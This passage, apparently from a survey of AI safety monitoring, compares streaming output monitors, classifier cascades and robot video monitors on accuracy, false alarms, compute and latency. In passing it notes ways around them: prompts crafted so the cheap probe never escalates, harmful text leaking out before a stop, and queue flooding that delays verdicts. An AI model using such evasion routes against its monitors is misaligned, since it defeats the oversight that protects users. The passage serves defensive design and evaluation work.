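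These targets account for most of ADTGuard's improvement over a simple classifier in live use. Wei and colleagues started with that classifier and added one part at a time, counting an alarm at any token as a verdict. The F1 on S-Eval rose from 86.05 to 86.09 with adaptive choice of layers, to 87.51 with the two recurrent networks, and to 93.58 with the new targets. The recurrent networks helped more with the verdict at the end of the answer, raising its F1 from 88.06 to 92.83. Using four layers instead of one improved the finished monitor by 1.7 points, but two layers were nearly as good as four. They don't report a version that always uses the same four layers, so it's unclear whether choosing layers afresh for each token is worthwhile.

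The refined targets helped mainly by reducing false alarms. When every token in a harmful answer kept a target of 1 throughout training, the monitor wrongly stopped 137 of 467 safe answers (29%) and missed 10 of 533 harmful ones (2%). With the refined targets, it wrongly stopped 38 safe answers (8%) and missed 31 harmful ones (6%). An 8% false-alarm rate would still be far too high for most services, though S-Eval's prompts are riskier than ordinary traffic and an operator could raise the threshold.

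The next table compares F1 scores when an alarm at any check counts as a verdict.

| Test set | ADTGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B |
|---|---|---|
| S-Eval | 93.6 | 92.8 |
| WildGuard prompts with new answers | 85.9 | 80.8 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| BeaverTails | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| WildGuard with its original answers | 73.9 | 78.3 |

Both monitors were trained on each dataset before the test, but ADTGuard was trained for five epochs and Qwen3Guard-Stream for one. On the first two datasets, Qwen3Guard-Stream also checked only every ten tokens. ADTGuard's small leads are therefore weak evidence that it is the better monitor. Its clearer advantage is that it doesn't need a second large model.

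ADTGuard adds 2.33 milliseconds per token, which slows the chatbot from about 53 tokens a second to 47. This added time hardly changes with the length of the prompt. The first token has a longer delay of 23 milliseconds, arriving after 127 milliseconds instead of 104. The chatbot computes a token's hidden states only when it processes that token to generate the next one, so the service has to hold each token for roughly one extra step.

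Harmful text can get through even when a monitor checks every token before release. In one example from Wei and colleagues, a user asked for polite-sounding ways to mock someone's weight. ADTGuard stopped the answer at token 105 of 236, after the user had received four of its ten taunts. This counts as a success in the F1 scores. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how early the monitor acts.

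### Escalating borderline cases

Like early exit, a cascade spends extra computation only on difficult cases, but it passes them to a separate classifier. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one for diffusion language models in *D²-Monitor*. These models start with a blank answer and fill it in over many steps, and at each step they can revise words anywhere in the text.

At each step *s*, a small linear probe computes a margin *d*ₛ, which is positive if the text looks unsafe and negative if it looks safe. A margin close to zero means that the probe can barely tell. The monitor counts these steps:

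*n* = number of steps where |*d*ₛ| < *τ*

If *n* is no more than a limit *λ*, the probe's majority verdict over all steps stands. Otherwise a larger probe takes over. Suppose the margins over eight steps are −2.1, −1.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.9, with *τ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 2. Steps 3, 4 and 5 are borderline, so *n* is 3, and the larger probe receives the hidden states from those three steps.

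The number of borderline steps is a good guide to a case's difficulty. The linear probe's F1 was about 30 points lower on the cases with the most borderline steps than on those with the fewest. On one diffusion model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the cascade scored 90.3 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, compared with 77.2 for the linear probe and 87.6 for a recurrent network that processed every step. The cascade used at most 0.18 million parameters per case on average, while the recurrent network used 2.57 million.

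A fine-tuned language-model monitor, Llama Guard 3 1B, did about as well as the cascades on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data. After training only on WildGuardMix, it scored 80.4 on ToxicChat, while the cascades scored between 71.6 and 75.3. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could try to write prompts that the linear probe confidently misjudges, so that they never reach the larger probe.

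The cascade reduces computation but not waiting time, because it counts borderline steps over the whole generation. That wait may be short. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, generates about 1,009 tokens a second, so a 600-token answer would take about 0.6 seconds instead of the 12 seconds in the running example. The test labels record whether the user's prompt is harmful, not whether the answer is, so the results don't show how soon the monitor would detect an answer turning harmful.

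### A cheap screen and a larger classifier

The cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* protects a chatbot in commercial use. A linear probe on the chatbot's activations screens every exchange as the chatbot writes, with smoothed scores as described earlier. When the score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two log-odds:

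*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the two stages make different mistakes. In tests on recorded attacks, the combination missed fewer attacks than either stage did alone.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges was flagged. The probe can therefore be far more sensitive than a monitor that stops answers by itself. But it can't be too selective, because the larger classifier never receives the exchanges the probe doesn't escalate. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%.

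The average computing cost per exchange is

cost = first stage + share escalated × second stage

An earlier version had a first-stage classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated roughly 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. For a chatbot the size of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion. With a probe as the first stage, the total falls to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving they report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of that used by Claude Opus 4.0.

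The new cascade also had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, with one in about 198,000 attempts. This is weak evidence that it is more robust than the earlier version, because a system with the earlier version's rate would do at least this well about half the time.

Cunningham and colleagues don't report how long each stage takes. Suppose the probe takes 1 millisecond and the larger classifier takes 200. The average is then

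1 + 0.055 × 200 = 12 milliseconds

The 12-millisecond average combines exchanges that stop at the probe, which take 1 millisecond, with escalated ones, which take 201. Since the system stops an answer only after the second stage, every harmful exchange it catches takes 201 milliseconds, nearly 17 times the average. At 50 tokens a second, the chatbot writes another ten tokens in that time. The median and even the 94th percentile would be 1 millisecond, so a report would have to give the delay on harmful exchanges separately.

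Queues can make the delay much longer. Suppose one processor runs the second stage and can handle five exchanges a second. If 80 exchanges arrive each second and the probe escalates 4.4 of them, the processor keeps up on average. If an attacker adds two exchanges a second that are suspicious enough to escalate, the queue grows by 1.4 a second. After a minute, 84 exchanges are waiting, and a new one waits about 17 seconds for its verdict. The larger classifier therefore needs enough spare capacity to handle an attack.

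A service can avoid exposure during the second stage by holding back only the escalated exchanges, as Cao and colleagues did with suspicious video chunks. About 94.5% of exchanges would then have no noticeable delay, and most of the rest would pause briefly before continuing.

### Fast and slow video monitors

A household robot may not be able to wait for a slow monitor's verdict. *HomeSafe-Bench* introduces HD-Guard, a cascade of two vision-language models that monitors video of the robot. The smaller model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, labels each frame green, yellow or red. Green means that the scene looks safe, and the system samples one frame a second. Red stops the robot immediately. Yellow means a possible danger, so the system raises the rate to five frames a second and sends a short clip to the larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking. It reasons about the objects, their movement and the likely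 physical consequences before it gives a verdict.

The smaller model keeps monitoring in the meantime, and if it outputs a red label, the robot stops without waiting for the larger model. This protects against dangers that become visually obvious, such as an imminent collision. It may not help when a robot puts a metal bowl in a microwave, because recognising that danger requires knowing what microwaves do to metal.

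The benchmark marks the point of no return in each video and sets the intervention deadline 200 milliseconds before it. Suppose the robot's dangerous intention becomes visible at time 0 and the point of no return comes at 2.5 seconds, so the deadline is 2.3 seconds. At one frame a second, the next frame arrives after half a second on average. If the smaller model labels it red at once, the robot stops with 1.8 seconds to spare. If the smaller model labels it yellow, the larger model must finish within those 1.8 seconds. If it needs three seconds, its verdict arrives at 3.5 seconds, too late to prevent the accident.

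The robot could instead pause whenever the smaller model gives a yellow label. With 20 yellow labels an hour and three seconds for each check, the pauses would add up to one minute an hour. Pausing would work for a robot holding a bowl in front of a microwave, but a robot pouring boiling water can't safely stop halfway. All 438 videos in the benchmark contain a hazard, so they can't show how often ordinary chores would trigger a yellow label.
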